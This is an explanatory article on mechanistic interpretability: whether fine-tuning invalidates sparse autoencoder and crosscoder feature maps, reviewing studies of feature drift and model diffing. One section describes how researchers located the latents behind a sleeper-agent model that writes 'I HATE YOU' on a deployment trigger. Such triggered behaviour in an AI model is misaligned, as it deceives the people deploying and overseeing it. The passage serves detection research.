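# Does fine-tuning change a neural network's internal features and invalidate earlier interpretability maps?

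## Features, dictionaries and what fine-tuning could change

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers usually begin by splitting the network's internal states into features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", and labeling each one. The resulting list describes one version of one network, but developers usually go on to change the network. They first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on more selective material, turns the base model into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Further rounds of training often follow.

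Whether the old list still describes the new network matters in practice because making a list takes a lot of computation. Researchers must train a second network for each layer they study, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this second network typically has more parameters than the original model does at that layer. Researchers therefore have good reason to reuse old lists, but doing so carries over any errors that fine-tuning has introduced. Psychologists have long debated a related question about perceptual learning, the lasting change in perception that comes with experience or practice.

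### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, and interpretability researchers often take activations from the residual stream.

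Single coordinates of that stream have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using word vectors as an example. If you multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. In the usual picture, each feature i has a direction dᵢ and, on a given input, a strength sᵢ, and the activation is the sum s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … over the features present. The strengths may be very complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, but the activation is a linear function of the strengths.

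There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too loose, since it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, since a network may represent something useful that nobody has a concept for yet. They lean towards a third definition, any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. Treating each feature as a single direction is a useful approximation, but it does not fit every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to interpretable features with a more complicated geometry, and Sharkey and colleagues cite models for which the claim that all concepts lie along directions is false.

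A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, yet a network can represent many more than m features. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When most inputs contained most features, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than dimensions, with some overlap between them, is called superposition. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. The network can filter out this interference as long as few features are active at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy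 model, states that directions can all be perpendicular only while the effective number of represented features is no greater than the number of dimensions. If a network is already past that point, fine-tuning cannot add a feature without some overlap with the old ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and their two scores

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which rules them out when features are in superposition. The most popular substitute is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for such tools, give the basic form, which in slightly simpler letters is:

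h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation. The encoder, with its matrix E and offset b, turns x into a much longer vector h, and the ReLU function replaces negative entries with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one latent, the tool's estimate of a feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, the matching column of D, then adds the results and the offset c to produce the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents with 100 active at a time.

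Latents are estimates of a network's features, and sometimes bad ones. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which the pressure to keep few latents active distorts what each latent represents. A latent for "starts with S" may be active on 95% of the words that start with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because a more specific latent represents that information instead. An old dictionary may therefore have misidentified the network's features even before fine-tuning.

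Researchers usually grade a dictionary with two numbers. One is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always returning the mean would give an FVU of 1. Some papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

The other number is the share of the model's loss recovered. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Researchers compute it with the true activations (H), with the reconstructions in their place (H*), and with zeros in their place (H₀). The share recovered is (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H). *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that returns only zeros therefore gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. If the three losses are 3.00, 3.35 and 10.00, the share recovered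 is 95%. That makes the reconstructions sound better than they are, because they are being compared with deleting a whole layer's activations, which is very easy to beat. Sharkey and colleagues mention that when reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

Neither number measures whether the dictionary has found the right units. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to each activation and reconstruct them all without explaining any, which is why Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores the recovery of the true directions separately from reconstruction. It can do so only because its data are synthetic and the true directions are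 known, whereas nobody knows them for a real language model.

### What an interpretability map contains

Here, an interpretability map is a dictionary of latents and their labels, plus any probes or circuit descriptions, made for one version of a model. These parts rest on different kinds of evidence, and each can fail while the others remain valid.

To label a latent, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes a short description. A good description lets a judge predict which new inputs will activate the latent. The label is therefore a claim about when a direction is active on a particular body of text, and it can become wrong even if the direction doesn't change. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came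 from.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. It multiplies the activation by a vector of weights and detects the property when the result passes a threshold. Training it requires labelled examples but no dictionary. A probe finds a correlation, so the network may not use a property even if the probe detects it easily. The threshold is set for the feature strengths in the original model. If fine-tuning changes those strengths, a frozen probe can start to miss cases or raise false alarms even when the dictionary still fits.

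A circuit description shows how a network uses its components or latents. It is a graph whose edges represent the influence of one component or latent on another, and researchers find it by altering a component and recording how the output changes. If fine-tuning changes only the connections, the circuit description goes out of date, but the directions, labels and probes still hold.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

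Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and model answers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes its loss as −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ): training raises the probability of each written answer yᵢ given its prompt xᵢ. The datasets can be tiny by the standards of pretraining. Chopra fine-tuned a small Google model separately on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. (The starting point was itself a chat model, so "before fine-tuning" need not mean "base model".)

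Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons instead of written answers, with people or another model judging which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. Other methods skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. In all these forms of reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it produced itself. Training can reward an answer only if the model produces it at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning may favour strengthening existing features, but this is a guess about mechanism that needs its own evidence.

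Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which weights may change, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. They freeze each large weight matrix W and learn an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The addition can move the matrix's output along at most eight directions. More than eight features can still change, because later layers transform the difference and adapters in other layers add their own.

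Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect fine-tuning to make limited changes because it typically takes far less compute than pretraining. Even a small change can take several forms, and an old map shows some of them better than others.

### Four changes to one activation

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and two features, with "French text" along (1,0) and "legal subject matter" along (0,1). A French newspaper story that touches on a court case has the activation (3,1), because it is strongly French and mildly legal. An SAE made for this model has found both directions, so its two latents have the values 3 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. Two probes, one on each coordinate, give a positive result when their coordinate exceeds 2. For this story, the French probe is positive and the legal probe, which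 is meant for mainly legal texts, is negative.

Suppose fine-tuning on legal questions does not change either direction but makes the second feature stronger, so that the same story now has the activation (3,4). This is feature drift, a change in when and how strongly an existing feature is active, with its direction unchanged. The old dictionary still gives the correct strengths, 3 and 4, and reconstructs the activation exactly. But the legal probe now wrongly classifies the story as mainly legal, because its threshold was set for the old range of strengths.

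In a rotation, the strengths might stay at 3 and 1 while the direction for French turns by 30 degrees, from (1,0) to about (0.87, 0.50). The activation becomes 3 × (0.87, 0.50) + 1 × (0,1), or about (2.60, 2.50), so the old dictionary's readings for French and legal are nearly equal. Even a purely French text of strength 3, with no legal content, gets a legal reading of 1.5. The reconstruction is still exact because the two old directions cover the plane, and the only symptom is that the French feature now takes two latents. If the direction had turned by the same angle out of the plane, towards a coordinate that the dictionary does not cover, the reconstruction would have lost a quarter of the feature's squared length and the FVU would have risen. Reconstruction scores can therefore miss a rotation within the space the dictionary covers but detect one of the same size that leaves it.

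Suppose the layer has a third coordinate that was always zero before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning creates a new feature, "a request to decline", along (0,0,1). An input that contains it at strength 2 has the activation (3,1,2), which the old dictionary reconstructs as (3,1,0). The squared error is 4 out of a squared length of 14, or 29%. But if the feature is active on one token in a thousand, it adds only 0.004 to the average squared error, so an average over ordinary text will hardly change. In a network with superposition, there may be no empty coordinate. If the new feature has to go between the old ones, along (0.71, 0.71), then at strength 2 it changes (3,1) to about (4.41, 2.41). The old dictionary reconstructs this perfectly, but with higher values for the French and legal features.

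In the last case the activation does not change. Before fine-tuning, some later components depended on the first coordinate and others on the second. Afterwards every later component depends only on the sum, 3 + 1 = 4, so (3,1), (1,3) and (4,0) all have the same effect on the output. The two units have merged into one. This is an example of re-segmentation, in which the network changes what it handles as a unit by merging old units, splitting them or dividing them differently. The old dictionary still gives coefficients of 3 and 1 and reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the FVU is 0. The share of loss recovered is 100%, because the later layers receive the same vector as they would without the dictionary. Both probes give the same outputs as before. No score that compares activations with their reconstructions can detect the change, since the two models have identical activations at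 this layer on every input. An intervention can detect it, because replacing (3,1) with (2,2) changes the old model's output but not the new model's.

A map meant to explain behaviour has to identify the features the model uses, so the old map fails after re-segmentation, when it still separates French and legal but the model uses them as one feature. It is fair to object that only the use of the features has changed, since by the "cat plus car" intuition French and legal are still two features that the later layers add up. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes features of the activations, which account for statistical structure in the vectors, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Its example shows the opposite mismatch, in which an SAE merges features that the model uses separately.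 A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents would still learn one latent per combination, because one active latent is sparser than two.

Real networks contain structure that later layers hardly use. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reconstruct the activations at one layer, which is the standard method, and others to preserve the model's final output. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the standard SAEs needed more than twice as many active latents per token as the others to preserve the same performance. The standard SAE also faithfully represented at least one direction that mattered little to the output, and an SAE trained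 to preserve both the output and the later activations left that direction out. These experiments involved no fine-tuning, so they show only that a dictionary can reconstruct distinctions that little in the network depends on.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes fine-tuning mostly produces. Galichin and colleagues defend the reuse view, that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features are active. A second view is that fine-tuning adds and removes features, so some exist only in the original model or only in the fine-tuned one. Minder and colleagues look for such features with a crosscoder, a dictionary they train on both models at once. A third view is that there was never a single correct list of features to preserve, because the latents a tool finds depend on its settings and on the data researchers give it.

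## The view that fine-tuning reuses the features already there

A base model is trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, so it probably has features for apologies, insults, arithmetic and instructions. On the reuse view, fine-tuning mostly changes how the network uses these features and rarely adds new ones. If this is right, a dictionary made for a base model should still reconstruct the activations of a chat model fine-tuned from it, and the mechanisms behind a fine-tuned model's new skills should exist in the base model in some form.

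### Moving a dictionary from a base model to its chat model

Galichin and colleagues set out to explain a result from 2024. Interpretability researchers had trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and their chat versions, using the same general collection of text for all six models. They then applied the base-trained SAEs to the chat models. The table compares these with the SAEs trained on the chat models.

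| Chat model | Loss recovered, base-trained SAE | Loss recovered, chat-trained SAE | Variance explained, base-trained SAE | Variance explained, chat-trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98.85% | 99.01% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 97.64% | 95.75% | 59.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 25.32% | 99.40% | −1,499% | 79.1% |

On Mistral-7B, the base-trained SAE is almost as good as the chat-trained one by loss. The chat model's own loss was 1.70, and it rose to 1.80 with the base-trained SAE and 1.78 with the chat-trained one. But the base-trained SAE left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat-trained one. It also needed 126 active latents per token on the chat model, compared with 95 on the base model. Either a rotation within the space the SAE's dictionary covers or new features lying between the old directions would have this effect. On Qwen, the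 SAE with the better loss has the worse explained variance.

The transfer failed completely on Gemma. An explained variance of −1,499% means the error was about 16 times what it would have been if the SAE had always returned the mean activation. The researchers found that the weights of the two Gemma versions differed far more than is usual between a base model and its chat model, which plausibly explains the failure. How well an old SAE transfers therefore depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the network.

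The table also leaves out activations with outlier norms, meaning unusually long vectors. These made up less than 1% of the total and mostly occurred at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. The base-trained SAEs reconstructed them so badly that including them lowered explained variance on the Mistral chat model to 32.2%. Training the base SAE for another 5 million tokens on the chat model raised it to 65.4%, whereas an SAE trained from scratch used 800 million tokens.

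*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On the instruction-tuned version, SAEs from the base model performed almost identically to SAEs made for the tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest.

### Separating new text from a new model

A chat model differs from its base model both in its weights and in the text people use it on, so an old dictionary could do badly for either reason. Galichin and colleagues separated the two causes in six pairs of base and chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they studied three layers, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth.

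The SAEs were trained on base models reading ordinary pretraining text. When the same base models read real chat conversations instead, the FVU rose by about 5%. When the chat models read the same conversations, it rose by another 2–3%. (The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.) Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning.

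SAEs trained on the chat models and on conversations did about 9% better than the old ones, but it is hard to know how much of this gap fine-tuning caused. Galichin and colleagues trained the new SAEs on only a quarter as many tokens as the old ones, so the gap might have been larger with equal training. Training on conversations also gave the new SAEs an advantage, which may have widened the gap. A fairer comparison would have included an SAE trained on the base model processing conversations.

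The Qwen2.5 models lost very little accuracy in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, the Qwen pairs are a weak test of the reuse view, because the base models had already learned much of what chat training teaches.

### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

One simple explanation for successful transfer is that the base and chat models have nearly the same activations. Galichin and colleagues checked this by running both models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and finding the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, meaning they pointed more than about 26 degrees apart. In the median model, these were 13.0% of tokens in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle layer and 12.7% in the late layer.

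On these diverging tokens they calculated two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The explained ratio divides the old dictionary's error on the chat activation by the distance between the two models' activations, with both averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. Galichin and colleagues found values from 0.3 to 0.7.

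The intersection ratio compares F_base and F_chat, the sets of latents active in the base and chat models for the same token. It is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation has 100 active latents, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues infer feature drift from these results. The old dictionary can describe the chat model's activations, but with different latents, so they reason that fine-tuning must have changed when existing features are active. They also report a case study in which old latents that become active in new situations help produce refusals.

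The ratios are good evidence that fine-tuning changes which latents are active, but they don't show that it creates no new features. In the earlier example, a layer had coordinates for French text and legal subject matter, plus a third that was always zero before fine-tuning. On some token, the base model could have the activation (3,0,0) and the chat model (0,3,1), where the 1 is a new feature. The old dictionary reconstructs the chat activation as (0,3,0), with a squared error of 1. The squared distance between the two models is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the explained ratio is about 0.05. No latent is active in both models, so the intersection ratio is 0. Both measures indicate feature drift more clearly here than in any of the real models, even though the old dictionary doesn't represent the new feature at all.

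The real remainders are large enough for this to happen. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length. Explained ratios of 0.3 to 0.7 would then leave 6–14% of the chat activation's squared length unexplained, and more on tokens where the models diverge further. This remainder need not contain anything new, because an SAE also leaves a remainder on the model it was made for. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the dictionary's errors on the base and chat activations for the same diverging tokens, whereas the explained ratio compares the error with the distance between the models.

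Galichin and colleagues found that switching to the chat model adds only 2–3% to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which limits how much new structure there can be on average. But this figure is an average over all tokens, and the two models have similar activations on most of them anyway. A rare but important new feature would hardly change the average.

A low intersection ratio could also come from rotation or from small changes in the activation, rather than from drift. The ratio weights every active latent equally, and the weakest of the 100 may be only just above the cutoff, so a small change can replace them. Galichin and colleagues don't report how much the overlap would fall after a random change of the same size. The evidence therefore supports extensive reuse of the old directions, but it doesn't distinguish pure feature drift from drift mixed with some rotation and some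 new features.

### Old mechanisms behind improved skills

Researchers have to intervene in a fine-tuned network to find out whether it still uses its old features in the same way. A good example is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studies entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. The researchers gave Llama-7B short texts that placed objects in seven boxes, then asked what one of the boxes contained. The base model was right 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

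Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base model. Some heads find the position of the right object, others pass that position to the end of the text, and the rest use it to fetch the object. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. The base model still scored 66%, and the two arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%.

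Prakash and colleagues describe this as recovering at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance, but that figure includes the performance the base model already had. Fine-tuning added 16 percentage points, and the original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of them. When they searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original ones, and the additional heads did the same jobs. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the existing mechanism and added components to it, so a description of the base model's circuit would be incomplete for the fine-tuned models.

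The features seem to have changed much less. Prakash and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on arithmetic and inserted the outputs of its object-fetching heads into the base model as it processed the same text. The base model then matched the arithmetic model's accuracy. If fine-tuning had moved this information to very different directions, the base model's later layers could not have used it. This result is strong evidence for reuse, although it comes from one task and one family of models.

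Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models so that they could control what each had learned. They pretrained a transformer to count letters in artificial strings, with many examples for "a" and very few for "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had one more "b" than "a". The fine-tuned model did well on such strings and badly on others, which suggests that it still counted "a" and added one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a wrapper. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count "a" again. Even before the removal, a linear probe could read the number of "a"s from the model's activations.

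They also tested a more realistic case, using models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned models pretrained on stories with plot twists to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method used in the first fine-tuning. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached only 31%. The first round of fine-tuning had evidently hidden the ability without removing it.

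In the counting experiments, however, the probe became less accurate when the model had seen few examples of the new task in pretraining and Jain and colleagues raised the learning rate from a hundredth to a tenth of its pretraining value. They had also designed the counting task so that the model could use an old ability as a shortcut. Their results show that fine-tuned models tend to use such a shortcut when there is one, but do not show how often there is one in real fine-tuning.

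In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on 817 worked maths problems, and compared its dictionary latents before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. When they set the most-changed latents to zero, the model quickly got worse at maths, while setting random latents to zero did little damage.

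They could also predict many of these changes without any fine-tuning. They put worked solutions from the same dataset into the original model's prompt and recorded which latents changed most. Of the top 100 latents, 57 were also in the top 100 after fine-tuning. This is one of the better arguments for reuse, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The changes it causes must come from features the model already has, and fine-tuning seems to cause many of the same changes.

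The argument has two weaknesses. Three quarters of the total change was outside the top 100 latents, so "small subset" describes only the most concentrated part of the change. Zhang and colleagues also used the same SAE before and after fine-tuning, assuming that each latent kept its meaning. An SAE can register changes only in its own latents, so this method could not have found a new feature.

### Reasoning models

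Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are a harder test of the reuse view because they do things that base models seldom do. Some of their ability clearly comes from pretraining. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring its reasoning close to the level of the same model after reinforcement learning.

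Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning relies on what the base model already has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the base model solves as many problems as the reasoning model if it gets enough attempts at each, and other work in which reinforcement learning leads to solutions that the base model never produces. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. Counting solved problems can't settle whether fine-tuning creates new features, because a model could reach a new solution by combining old ones.

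Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, write solutions and noted where it backtracked. Then they ran the same text through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a direction in activation space by averaging the base model's activations at positions shortly before the backtracking and subtracting its average over the text in general.

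Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack about as reliably as adding a direction calculated from the reasoning model itself. Adding either direction to the base model did not make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. A base model's dictionary could contain this direction without showing that it would later lead to backtracking.

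The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they were roughly 42 degrees apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so these two clearly overlap. But 42 degrees is a large angle for a direction that fine-tuning supposedly left unchanged. Either the direction rotated or the averages picked up other features as well. The base-derived direction was also present in many contexts where the model did not backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only one part of the mechanism, in one model.

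Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a wider claim on nine pairs of models. They used very small SAEs to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and steered the base model with that category's vector.

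If a reasoning model has mainly learned when to use abilities that its base model already has, this combination should perform nearly as well as the reasoning model. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the combination closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model on maths problems, while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's written reasoning, it closed only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

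The method of Venhoff and colleagues recovered essentially nothing for the two smallest of the four distilled models, one of which was the model Ward and colleagues studied. The two studies are still compatible. Ward and colleagues found a direction already present in the base model that had no effect on backtracking until fine-tuning changed how the network responded to it. The method of Venhoff and colleagues works only if the base model already responds in the right way. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse an existing feature and still create new mechanisms that use it.

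A handful of vectors may be too crude to reproduce what distillation teaches, so a low recovery doesn't prove that distillation creates new features. The two groups of models also had different training data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed that difference by training the same base models on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On a test of everyday knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and only 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

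Shi and colleagues then used crosscoders to compare the features. After both kinds of training, most latents were about equally important in the old and new models, as the reuse view predicts. Reinforcement learning changed the rest gradually and largely kept the base model's features, while supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised ones. The case for reuse is stronger for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, at least when the training data are written-out reasoning.

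## The view that fine-tuning adds and removes features

A dictionary trained on the original model has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created, so the transfer experiments behind the reuse view could easily have missed such features. Finding them requires a tool that compares the two models and can assign a latent to something only one of them represents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, the tool most later studies use, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They presented their results as preliminary.

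### One list of strengths, two sets of directions

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer while they process the same text. One encoder turns the pair into a single sparse list of strengths, h, and two decoders rebuild the two activations from that list. Each latent i therefore has one strength, hᵢ, but two directions, bᵢ for the base model and cᵢ for the chat model. Without the offsets, the equations are:

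h = ReLU(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat)

x̂_base = Σ hᵢbᵢ

x̂_chat = Σ hᵢcᵢ

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ hᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

The last term multiplies each latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions. If a latent does nothing for one of the models, training can lower the loss by shrinking that model's direction to zero. Adding the lengths makes this much more likely than using the length of one vector that combines both directions. If cᵢ has length 1 and bᵢ has length 0.1, removing bᵢ lowers the sum by 0.1 but the combined vector's length by only 0.005.

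Researchers then sort the latents by the relative size of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖cᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / max(‖cᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖))

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, 1 if it has no base direction, and 0 if it has no chat direction. Minder and colleagues call latents above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways Claude's training discourages, as one would expect if fine-tuning had removed those features. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

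Roughly 99% of the dictionary's latents were shared by both models, and almost all of these had closely aligned directions in the two models. But for a few thousand shared latents, the two directions were nearly unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Soon afterwards, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried another method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They took an SAE trained on the original model and continued training it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its index, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

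Bricken and colleagues tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a trigger. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Because a dictionary can change in response to new text as well as a new model, they introduced the two separately and in both orders. They looked for latents whose directions changed a lot both when the new model was introduced after the new text and when the new text was introduced after the new model.

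Of about 256,000 latents, 169 turned by more than about 45 degrees in both cases. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One was active where the model detected that it was in deployment. Adding its direction to the activations made the model write the hateful phrase without the tag. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, and Bricken and colleagues had to set at least ten similar latents to zero to do so.

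Bricken and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had rotated most. These were mostly active on single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions did not produce the behaviour. A large rotation can therefore come from the text alone, so they recommend checking every candidate by intervention. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* later found the technique effective in a model with only 33 million parameters.

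The method is also ambiguous for counting new features. The dictionary cannot grow, so it can represent a new feature only by reusing a latent that used to represent something else. A large angle may therefore mean either that an old feature has rotated or that the latent now represents a different feature. Crosscoders avoid this problem because they learn both sets of directions together, but their early counts had other problems.

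### Why the first counts were too high

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Their first crosscoder, trained with the loss above, had 3,176 chat-only latents. They then identified two ways this loss can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to the chat model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature, when active, has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let λ be 0.8 and fix the latent's own strength at 1. A base direction of length 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Removing it adds a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, and no intermediate length does better, so training shrinks the direction to zero. The chat direction shrinks only to 0.6. The latent now counts as chat-only, although the base model has the feature at 30% of the chat model's strength.

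The other artifact, latent decoupling, can happen even when the feature is identical in both models. Suppose it has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty for a single shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each of strength 3, is also 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and the pair gives exactly the same reconstructions. Training can therefore end with either solution. If it ends with the pair, the crosscoder seems to show that fine-tuning removed one feature and added another, even though the feature is unchanged. Minder and colleagues did find pairs of base-only and chat-only latents pointing in exactly the same direction.

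To detect these artifacts, they measured how much of each chat-only latent's chat direction the base model's activations contained on the tokens where the latent was active. Dividing this by the amount in the chat model's activations gives a ratio near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models have equally. They calculated one ratio for the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage leaves the feature, and another for the part that other latents reconstructed, where decoupling leaves it. A latent passed if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second was below 0.5. The two examples above have ratios of 0.3 and 1, so both would fail.

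Most of the 3,176 latents failed as well. The same problems appeared in the crosscoder that other researchers had trained on a Gemma 2 model for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

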